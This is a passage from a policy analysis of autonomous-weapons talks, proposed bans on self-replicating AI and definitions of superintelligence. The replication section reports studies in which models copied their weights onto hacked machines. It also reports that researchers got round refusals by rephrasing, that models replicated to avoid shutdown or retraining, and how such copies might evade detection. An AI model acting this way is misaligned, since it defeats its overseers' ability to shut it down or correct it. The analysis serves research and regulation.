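| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Hold talks | Five years | No |
| **Adopted on 21 November** | **Elaborate by consensus** | **Two years** | **Left open** |

The parties adopted the last line of the table early on Saturday, after an all-night session. The Group of Governmental Experts is to elaborate an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said governments would decide on its status at the end of the two years.

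Delegations took hours to agree on the verb. Some would not accept "negotiate", Thöni told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The change may make little practical difference to the experts, since drafting by consensus means bargaining over each line. But it lets opponents say in 2028 that they did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

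The conference failed to meet Guterres's goal, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026 with no treaty and no commitment to one. The outcome also fell well short of what the seven countries proposed. The United States did not get everything it wanted either, because the deadline is three years earlier than it asked for and a binding result remains possible. According to InfoCom, a diplomat from a pro-treaty country told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse, which seems fair. For this mandate to lead to a treaty, the experts still have to agree on a text by consensus, and the parties have to adopt it as law, also by consensus.

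### What the opponents want

The United States, Russia and Israel all set out their views at a preparatory meeting in September, and none of them rejected further talks.

The American delegate praised the experts' text and asked for more time. The United States thinks the group still has to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. The delegate suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which states describe their own practice. In early October the United States turned these suggestions into its proposal for five years of work on a non-binding document. It argues that guidelines are enough because international law already provides a framework for warfare.

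Some of these questions are open, and a treaty that answered them badly could be hard to correct. However, the need for more study does not explain why the five-year proposal would have decided in advance that the result should be non-binding.

Russia's delegate was blunter. He wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions" and repeated that existing law already covers the weapons. He called the CCW the best possible platform and said taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive. Israel called the CCW the most appropriate forum, stressed that the agreed elements do not prejudge what kind of document might follow, and offered to continue "the constructive discussion".

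The United States, Russia and Israel get most of the attention, but the parties might not have a consensus even if all three dropped their objections. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument outright. China favours one "when conditions are ripe", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls deliberately ambiguous in AFP's report.

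### The case for negotiating now

Austria's delegate argued that without common rules each government will interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine the law. New Zealand's delegate wanted common obligations and a lasting framework. Both thought the experts had identified the important disagreements and that only negotiations could resolve them. Brazil said it would not accept a simple extension of the old mandate, and Panama suggested that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

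The Red Cross delegate told the meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The organisation thought disputes such as whether to prohibit weapons that target people should be addressed in the negotiations, not used as a reason to postpone them. Stop Killer Robots thought one year would be enough. After the conference, it called the new mandate "watered-down".

Some treaty supporters would accept a text that is not entirely binding. Switzerland would accept a combination of legal and political commitments, and Norway wanted room for practical guidelines alongside prohibitions. Germany told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting another mandate that everyone could accept. A compromise that combines a short list of binding prohibitions with a longer set of guidelines is probably the best that treaty supporters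 can hope for from the CCW in 2028.

The campaigners are right that more discussion alone is unlikely to produce agreement, because the main opponents understand the proposals well enough and do not want to be bound. But negotiations under the CCW would face the same opposition, and any party could block the finished text. When the parties did not agree in November to negotiate a treaty, the campaigners lost a public commitment and perhaps a year or more, but they were not close to getting a treaty.

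### Who blocked what?

Many accounts of the November conference blame Russia, and there is strong evidence that it obstructed the procedure. Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). AFP had reported beforehand that Moscow wanted to stop the European Union, an observer, from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine.

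The official transcripts show that this dispute was building by 31 August, when Russia's delegate accepted the expert group's rules of procedure conditionally. Russia would regard its consent as void if outside organisations, including regional ones, "politicised" the work or accused a party of anything. In November the dispute forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, so the parties did not carry out their regular review of how states are applying the existing protocols. Nakamitsu called this "very unfortunate" at a time of growing conflict.

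It is less clear who defeated the negotiating mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, the talks collapsed after Russian objections, but activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times blamed both Russia and the United States. Thöni did not name the delegations that rejected the word "negotiate". The American proposal and the October vote show that Washington also opposed a binding mandate, so Russia probably would not have had to block one alone. "Collapse" is also a misleading description of the whole conference, which did adopt a mandate.

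The September transcript leaves little doubt about Russia's general position, although Reuters wrote on the opening day that Russia had not publicly stated its position going into the talks. Reuters may be right about the particular proposals. The transcript only partly supports the common claim that the United States, Russia and Israel all consider existing law sufficient. Russia's delegate said so directly, the American delegate spoke of clarifying how the law applies, and Israel's did not address the point.

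### How one state can stop the rest

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision that the other 127 support. This veto also applies to procedure, which is how an argument about who may speak could stop a conference on weapons from starting its work. In September, Russia's delegate took the principle further, saying that a new subject should come up for targeted discussion only if everyone already agreed to discuss it.

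A state rarely has to use its veto formally. If it tells the chair that it cannot accept a paragraph, the chair will usually weaken or remove that paragraph to save the rest of the text. This would explain most of the deletions in September. Consensus also favours states that oppose new rules, because the law stays as it is when talks fail. They can wait, while supporters have to keep offering concessions.

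A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States or Russia would not need a veto to avoid being bound. Either could let the others adopt a protocol and stay out. But a treaty can put pressure on states outside it, by making their weapons disreputable and by helping to establish customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. Türkiye recorded that its acceptance of the September text did not amount to recognising such rules, and India is worried about stigma. A veto lets a government prevent both kinds of pressure by stopping the standard from being adopted.

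In 2003, the parties to the CCW agreed a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mainly concerns clearing up after the fighting. The Guardian's claim that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years is therefore slightly too harsh. Norway cited the 2003 negotiations as a model for combining diplomats with technical experts.

A serious argument for consensus is that it keeps the states with the weapons in the negotiations. Singapore's delegate acknowledged that many see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but argued that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and operate autonomous weapons did not join. However, consensus cannot guarantee that they will join, because a government can spend years weakening a text and then refuse to ratify it.

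### Would another forum do better?

Supporters of a treaty have three ways around the veto, one of them within the CCW itself. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can send the Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and he then asks all the parties for their views. If at least 65 agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every country. Panama suggested exploring this option in September. The 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate would be just enough, but some may not be willing to do so over the objections of the major powers. Article 8 also determines only whether the conference meets, and opponents would probably demand that it decide by consensus too.

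The General Assembly could instead start negotiations by majority vote. Human Rights Watch prefers this forum because every UN member can take part and negotiations could cover matters that the Geneva talks have neglected, including human rights law, ethics and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Negotiators there could also try to restore much of what the experts removed. The October vote suggests that a majority for starting negotiations would be easy to find.

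A group of willing states could also write a treaty among themselves, as supporters of the landmine ban did. They could move quickly and exclude any government that wanted only to weaken the text. Stop Killer Robots has little preference about which route states take, as long as they begin.

All three would probably produce a stronger treaty sooner, but perhaps without the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out at first, and China, India and Türkiye might well do the same. *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP article in The Times of Israel, mentions reports that Russia has used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine. A treaty without Russia would not directly stop that. It could still prevent its members from building or buying the weapons, which matters because most countries are not yet committed to them. It could also make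 it harder for manufacturers to find customers and suppliers.

Also, fewer than 163 governments are ready to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against such a move because competing forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea made a similar point. Brazil, one of the seven countries behind the treaty proposal, still considers the CCW the best path, but added that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

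A treaty negotiated outside the CCW now looks like the better option for a government that wants binding rules soon, because nothing so far suggests that the main opponents will accept such rules by 2028. A government that cares mainly about American, Russian and Chinese participation has more reason to wait, though it may still get only guidelines. Governments do not have to choose yet, because they can prepare negotiations elsewhere while their experts continue in Geneva. Those preparations might also help the Geneva talks. Russia, Israel and the United States have all said that they want the subject to stay in the CCW, so they have a reason to make concessions if they believe the others are about to leave.

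## What would a ban on self-replicating AI forbid, and can AI already copy itself?

Self-replication means an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without a human doing the work. In tests, some models have done this when researchers told them to and gave them an easy target. No language model seems to have spread this way outside a test. A ban could forbid the ability to self-replicate, the act of doing so without authorisation, or building and releasing systems likely to do it. Taken literally, a ban on the ability would cover models that anyone can already download.

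### Why campaigners single out copying

Most plans for controlling AI rely on switching the system off as a last resort. While a model runs in one data centre, its operator can stop the program or cut the power. Once copies run on computers owned by different people in different countries, shutting down one leaves the others running, and each may be able to make more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research, points out that defenders then have to disable every copy.

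Ordinary computer worms have copied themselves for decades. A worm built around an AI model could also work out how to get into machines its makers had never seen and change its approach when defenders responded.

Replication mainly makes other failures harder to undo, rather than being a catastrophe in itself. A faulty or malicious agent that cannot copy itself stops being a problem once someone turns it off. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a set of replication tests called *RepliBench*. The hypothetical consequences described in its introduction range from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

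A complete copy of an AI agent includes the model's weights, its instructions, and the software that lets the model act, which developers call a harness. The weights of commercial models such as Claude and GPT stay on the companies' servers, so these models would have to steal their own weights to copy themselves. Researchers therefore mostly test replication with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

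### Ability, act and likelihood

The Global Call's example would ban the ability to self-replicate, while the rule published by the World Economic Forum would ban only the act. A ban on building or releasing systems that are likely to replicate falls between the two. Whether it covers a system depends partly on the system's capability and partly on whether it tries to replicate, which Air and colleagues call propensity.

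A regulator would also need different evidence for each ban. To check the ability, it could tell the system to copy itself in a sealed test. To prove the act, it would have to find a copy and show that nobody had authorised it. Likelihood is the hardest to measure, because the regulator must give the system a chance to copy itself without telling it to, and then predict what it will do in untested conditions.

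Leading AI companies once treated the ability to self-replicate as a warning sign that called for stronger safeguards, but they have since relaxed their policies. Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the relevant thresholds of its safety policy in 2026, according to Air and colleagues, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### What a replicating system would have to do

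Early work treated replication as one part of a larger problem. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges.

RepliBench divides the problem further. UK AISI worked backwards from an agent spreading across the internet and identified four things the agent would have to do:

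- obtain resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- obtain its own weights from wherever its developer keeps them
- replicate onto other computers and start working there
- persist, by keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control

The institute wrote 20 evaluations covering these components. In one, the agent had to open an account with a cloud provider. In another, it had to set up copies of itself on a network of machines, and the copies had to be able to do the same. Everything ran in a closed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services.

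In 2025 no model could do everything on the list. The best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models were good at renting computers and handling payments. They failed completely at the identity check a financial service might require, and they struggled to get weights past realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running.

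UK AISI concluded from this only that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, while a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The scores may have understated what the models could do, because some models identified the environment as a simulation and refused, and others reported tasks as finished without doing anything. According to Air and colleagues, the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent by the end of 2025.

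### Copying on command

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication. Their first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported success with two AI systems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) tested 32 open models ten times each. The researchers told each model to replicate itself as a new running instance and gave it the log-in details for the copy's destination. The model had to transfer its files, install missing software and start the copy. An attempt succeeded only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a greeting.

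Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The best two, from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. A model with about 14 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30 percent. Models with higher general ability tended to do better.

OpenAI and Google had recently rated the replication risk of more capable models as low. The task probably explains Fudan's different result more than the models do. The original and the copy ran in separate compartments of one physical server, and the model did not have to steal its weights, earn money or break into anything. The study shows that the copying itself is fairly easy once a model has access to its weights and a suitable machine.

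In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported more than a thousand runs that added a break-in to the test. An agent had to find a planted weakness in another machine, take control of that machine, and install a working model there. Open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of a Qwen model instead.

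| Model | Weights to install | Working copies, leaving out refusals | The same, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
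| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Opus 4's 6 percent and Opus 4.6's 81 percent are comparable because both models did the same task. Palisade also reports 6 percent for Qwen3.5-122B, but that figure is not comparable to the 81 percent, because it measures how often the model copied its own weights in the harder versions of the test. Opus 4.6 set up a different model, so it did not replicate by the definition above.

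Refusals also affected the results in the table. GPT-5.4 declined the task in more than half of its runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 62 percent. These refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often get round them by describing the task differently. The larger Qwen model had more trouble getting a copy to work than breaking in. When it did not refuse, it gained full control of the target in 64 percent of runs, but more than two-thirds of the runs in which it gained control failed before the copy was working.

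In a final test, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers had prepared all four machines, and they stopped the experiment after the copy in India.

Copying a model usually requires a machine with expensive AI chips, which limits where it could spread. Anthropic tested cheaper hardware in a report of 12 October 2026. A small Qwen model set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In a simplified network of eight simulated devices, the much larger GLM-5.2 installed a working model on all eight in four of five trials,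 and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and was far too big for the devices, so it installed a small Llama model on them rather than a copy of itself. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

Models capable enough to spread reliably are thus still too large for cheap devices. Anthropic expected a small enough model to be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. That model might still run very slowly. Fifteen cheap television boxes working together ran a medium-sized model at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three seconds.

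### Does AI copy itself without being told?

The Fudan and Palisade success rates measure ability, since the researchers told the models to replicate. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has studied what agents do without that instruction. In its 2025 risk report, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, agents had to keep an online AI service running smoothly as demand rose and fell. They had access to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of computers, and could start more copies of themselves.

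*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models started far too many copies, while others kept to their limits. Larger models within the same family were riskier, but some highly capable models behaved perfectly, so ability alone did not predict the risk. The threat of a shutdown could lead a model to replicate even when its instructions prohibited it. Air and colleagues report that in a similar 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, also with Kubernetes, more than half of the models attempted to replicate under pressure.

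The laboratory's February 2026 report covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several Chinese models, and adds a harsher test. The agent has to keep its service available while an automatic process repeatedly shuts the service down to free up computers. Often it can do so only by starting an independent copy elsewhere in the same group of machines.

These tests show that a system can replicate because it is pursuing an ordinary goal too single-mindedly. An agent whose job is to keep a service running has a good reason to start another copy, just as an engineer would, so the tests do not show that models want to survive. The finding still matters for a ban that depends on how likely a system is to replicate.

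There is some evidence, all from staged situations, that AI systems sometimes copy themselves to avoid being shut down or retrained. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on another task learned that humans intended to shut it down and copied itself without instructions. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after being trained on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. However, UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations by the end of 2025.

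In 2026 several developers and testers disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked real computer systems. Anthropic's four incidents do not look like replication, because Anthropic found that each involved a single instance of a model pursuing its assigned task without coordinating with other agents. Anthropic's assessment does not cover the incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI, so it cannot rule out copying there.

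### Would it work outside the laboratory?

After the study came out, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish warned that a rogue AI might soon be impossible to shut down because it could spread to thousands of computers. But Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly as comparing many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expecting far less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

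This criticism is largely right about the experiment. Each target had one simple, planted weakness and no defences, and it stored log-in details where a real application rarely would. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but reply that models are getting better at breaking in anyway and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. The Anthropic incidents support the first point, because more recent models did get into real companies' systems. Neither the experiment nor the incidents show that a model could find enough suitable machines to keep spreading. Palisade expects this to be the main bottleneck, since few servers on the internet have the right chips, and fewer still are open to attack.

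Critics also point out that the models were following instructions. That matters a great deal for whether an AI system might escape on its own initiative, but hardly at all for whether criminals or governments might release one deliberately, because they can give the same instructions. All the Qwen models in the study are free to download, and the smaller ones ran on a single chip that cost one or two dollars an hour to rent. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a university-led prototype of an AI virus that runs its model on the computers it has taken over.

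The copies are also large. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B meant moving about 119 gigabytes. O'Reilly suggested that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very conspicuous. Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expect such transfers to look suspicious, and consider replication by the most powerful models infeasible for now. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, agrees that a current large model could not spread covertly, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

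Palisade replies that large model files are routine traffic in companies that work with AI, and that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder. The reply is partly convincing, because the companies that own suitable chips are often the same ones where a large transfer would attract little attention. But the ten-day figure comes from intrusions in general, and most intruders try to avoid detection. A model that takes over a company's most expensive machines would probably be easier to notice. At present, a deliberate release against poorly protected AI servers is plausible, but an uncontrollable worldwide spread is not. Smaller models would weaken both the objection about size and the objection about the shortage of suitable machines.

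### Three wordings and three ordinary cases

Copying is easier to define than "power seeking", as the OECD essay argued, but the definition becomes harder to apply once it has to separate dangerous copying from everyday computing. Consider these three possible rules:

- **Ability:** No one may develop an AI system capable of replicating itself without authorisation.
- **Act:** No AI system may replicate itself without authorisation.
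- **Likelihood:** No one may build or release an AI system that is likely to replicate itself without authorisation.

| Case | Ability | Act | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that automatically starts extra copies of a model | Illegal if the model could replicate on its own, whatever the service does | Legal within limits that the operator approved | Legal if the model reliably keeps to those limits |
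| Safety test in a sealed environment | A successful copy is evidence of a violation | Legal if the tester approved the copying | Legal, and useful for showing compliance |
| Freely downloadable model | Illegal if someone can get it to replicate | Legal to publish, illegal to let loose | Depends on whether misuse by others counts |

Suppose a shop's chatbot runs on a cloud service that starts four more copies of the model for the lunchtime rush and stops them in the afternoon. Usually a simple program does this by following an engineer's rule, so the model is not replicating itself. The case is harder if the operator gives the job to an AI agent, as in the Shanghai tests. The Beijing scientists' list requires people to both approve and help, but nobody helps when the agent starts the copies. A workable rule would have to accept approval in advance, for example for up to twenty copies on the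 operator's own machines. An agent that started two hundred would then break the rule, even if it was only trying to serve customers quickly.

The ban on the ability to self-replicate would discourage safety testing, because a developer who tests a model and sees it replicate has produced evidence against itself, while one who never tests has nothing to report. The ban on the act of replicating avoids this problem when the tester tells the model to copy itself, because the tester has authorised the copy. It works less well for the most informative tests, which check whether the model will copy itself against instructions. Those tests need an explicit exemption, with conditions on how securely the researchers must contain the model.

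Freely downloadable models are the hardest case. A strict ban on the ability to self-replicate would make it illegal to publish Qwen3.6-27B and probably many weaker models, including some of the eleven that succeeded at Fudan. It would come too late for models that people have already downloaded. The ban on the act of self-replication would apply to whoever let the model copy itself, not to the publisher. But a criminal who orders a model to copy itself onto strangers' computers has, in a sense, authorised the copying. The rule therefore has to specify whose authorisation counts, and the obvious choice is the owner of the computer that receives the copy.

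How strict the likelihood rule is depends on whether the regulator considers changes that users can make to a model. A published model might never replicate in normal use, yet do so readily after users remove its safety training, which they can do by training it a little further. The rule does little about open models if the regulator ignores such changes, but becomes almost as strict as a ban on ability if the regulator counts them.

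### What counts as a copy of "itself"?

All three wordings contain the word "itself", which would exclude some of the most worrying experiments, such as those in which Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen and GLM-5.2 installed Llama. A ban would have a large gap if a system could avoid it by spreading a different model.

A system can also spread without moving any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, points out that about 50 kilobytes of text files define such an agent. The agent could set up those files on another computer and keep using the same commercial model over the internet. A transfer that small would probably go unnoticed. The company that runs the model could cut off the agent's access, but only if it could tell the agent from its other customers.

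Hintze demonstrates a third route, in which a model writes out a program that trains a new model, and the new model can then write out the same program. Five of nine leading models wrote a program that worked for at least two generations. The offspring were tiny and could only reproduce, and Hintze thinks a large model cannot yet feasibly pass on its abilities by teaching a new one. But a ban on copying weights would not cover this route. If the offspring were more capable than the parent, the process would also be recursive self-improvement.

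A better rule would be based on what the AI system creates, not which files it copies. It could forbid letting an AI system set up another AI agent that can keep operating without the original, if the owner of the computer it runs on has not agreed to it or has allowed fewer agents. This rule would allow the chatbot service and the approved safety test, and it would apply equally whether the new agent had the same weights, different weights or only the same text files.

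Such a rule would still apply only after the first forbidden copy existed, when switching off the original may no longer be enough. Preventing that copy would also require limits on releasing models, and regulators would have to decide how much copying ability is too much. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, produced 16 working copies in 59 attempts on targets that researchers had made easy.

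## Can superintelligence and self-improving AI be defined well enough to ban?

No draft law yet defines superintelligence precisely enough for an inspector to measure it. The drafts instead rely on measures that are easier to observe, such as the size of a training run, a model's skill at hacking, or the use of AI to do AI research. Some of these tests would cover models that companies already sell, and others would miss dangerous models within a few years. An imprecise definition could be enough if a regulator had to approve each system before anyone built it, but it would be a poor basis for prison sentences.

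In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement contained no legal text, but three drafts show what a ban might look like.

### The three drafts

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's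 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models. The proposal is a moratorium because the restrictions would last only until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think might take decades.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published its draft months earlier, so the wording may since have changed. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, or to automate AI research. The Home Secretary could temporarily suspend other activities and, in an emergency,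 could order a company to stop for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

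The American bill also forbids any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. This prohibition may matter more than the headline one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, notes that the bill lists six such traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company.

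| | Draft agreement | UK bill, ControlAI's draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is AI that ... | is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | can seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities | exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Banned for good | Nothing | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait |
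| Only paused | Training above 10^24 operations and some research | Whatever the Home Secretary orders a company to stop | Systems that take 10^25 operations or more to train |
| The pause starts when ... | the agreement takes effect | the minister reasonably believes there is a material risk | the law takes effect |
| The pause ends when ... | superintelligence can be developed safely | the order expires or the minister withdraws it | the new department is staffed and has set rules |
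| Status | Proposal by researchers | Before Parliament, without government support | In committee |

None of the three is close to becoming law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The British government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

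The American bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even a sympathetic group, the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that it wanted a more measured approach.

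### Better than humans at what?

The most intuitive way to define superintelligence is to compare a system with humans, and the American sponsors have already had to rewrite their comparison. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

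OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals humans across most kinds of thinking. If Brockman was right, the sponsors had proposed a permanent ban on a product OpenAI had just released. In the bill they introduced three weeks later, the ban applied only to systems that exceed humans across "most domains", according to their press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

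The strongest models of late 2026 have mixed results under the newer wording. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, unproven since 1859, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A day after the proof was released, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

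Whether such models exceed humans in most domains depends partly on which humans they are compared with. A typical adult cannot translate a contract into Japanese, find a bug in a large program or explain a tax treaty. The best models plausibly already outperform that person at most desk work, and by that standard the bill would permanently ban products that millions of people use. They probably do not outperform the best specialists in most fields. The answer also depends on how a court counts domains, since mathematics could be one domain or fifty.

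The draft agreement's definition has the opposite fault. If a system must be smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks, one lasting weakness would exempt it. A model might plan military campaigns better than any general and still fail at a visual puzzle that children find easy. This flaw does little harm to the agreement, because its main prohibitions depend on compute and the type of research, so an inspector would seldom have to decide whether a finished system was superintelligent.

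S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, adds another condition. According to Congress Docket, a third-party bill tracker, its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. This would help exclude a program that only answers questions, however capable, but would be less useful for excluding agents, which developers are building to work alone for longer.

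American officials may soon use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. In September, Trump said that US government documents would from then on refer to "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Any treaty with the United States banning superintelligence would have to state that it does not ban all AI.

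### Power to defeat the authorities

The British draft calls a system superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This test doesn't require comparing the system's intelligence with a human's. The second half of the American definition, about destroying or disempowering humanity, similarly depends on the harm a system could do.

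A definition based on power is closer to what supporters of a ban fear than one based on outperforming people. Under it, a program that diagnosed cancer better than any doctor would stay legal unless it could also overpower the state. This also fits better with the views of Casar, who has said that he is excited about medical breakthroughs from AI.

However, the British wording is broader than it sounds. A system qualifies if it can "circumvent" the "police forces" and serious damage to national security could result, even if it does not act on its own. If criminals could use a current model to shut down several hospitals, and the model covered its tracks well enough that the police could not trace them, a prosecutor could argue that the model already counts as superintelligent. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems would make that argument more plausible,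 although none of those agents defeated a government.

Sobel's earlier proposal was narrower. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to do all three autonomously to meet this definition. Today's models would almost certainly fall outside it, and so might a system that could seize control of one country without disturbing the rest.

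A definition based on power also cannot be tested directly, because nobody would let a system try to defeat the army. The draft leaves unclear what "can" means for a system in a sealed laboratory. If it covers only what the system could do while confined, a dangerous model is legal until it gets out, but if it includes what the system could do once released, the court has to rely on predictions.

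ControlAI's answer is to regulate four "precursor skills" that an evaluator can test more safely:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire staff, services or infrastructure
- designing or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones

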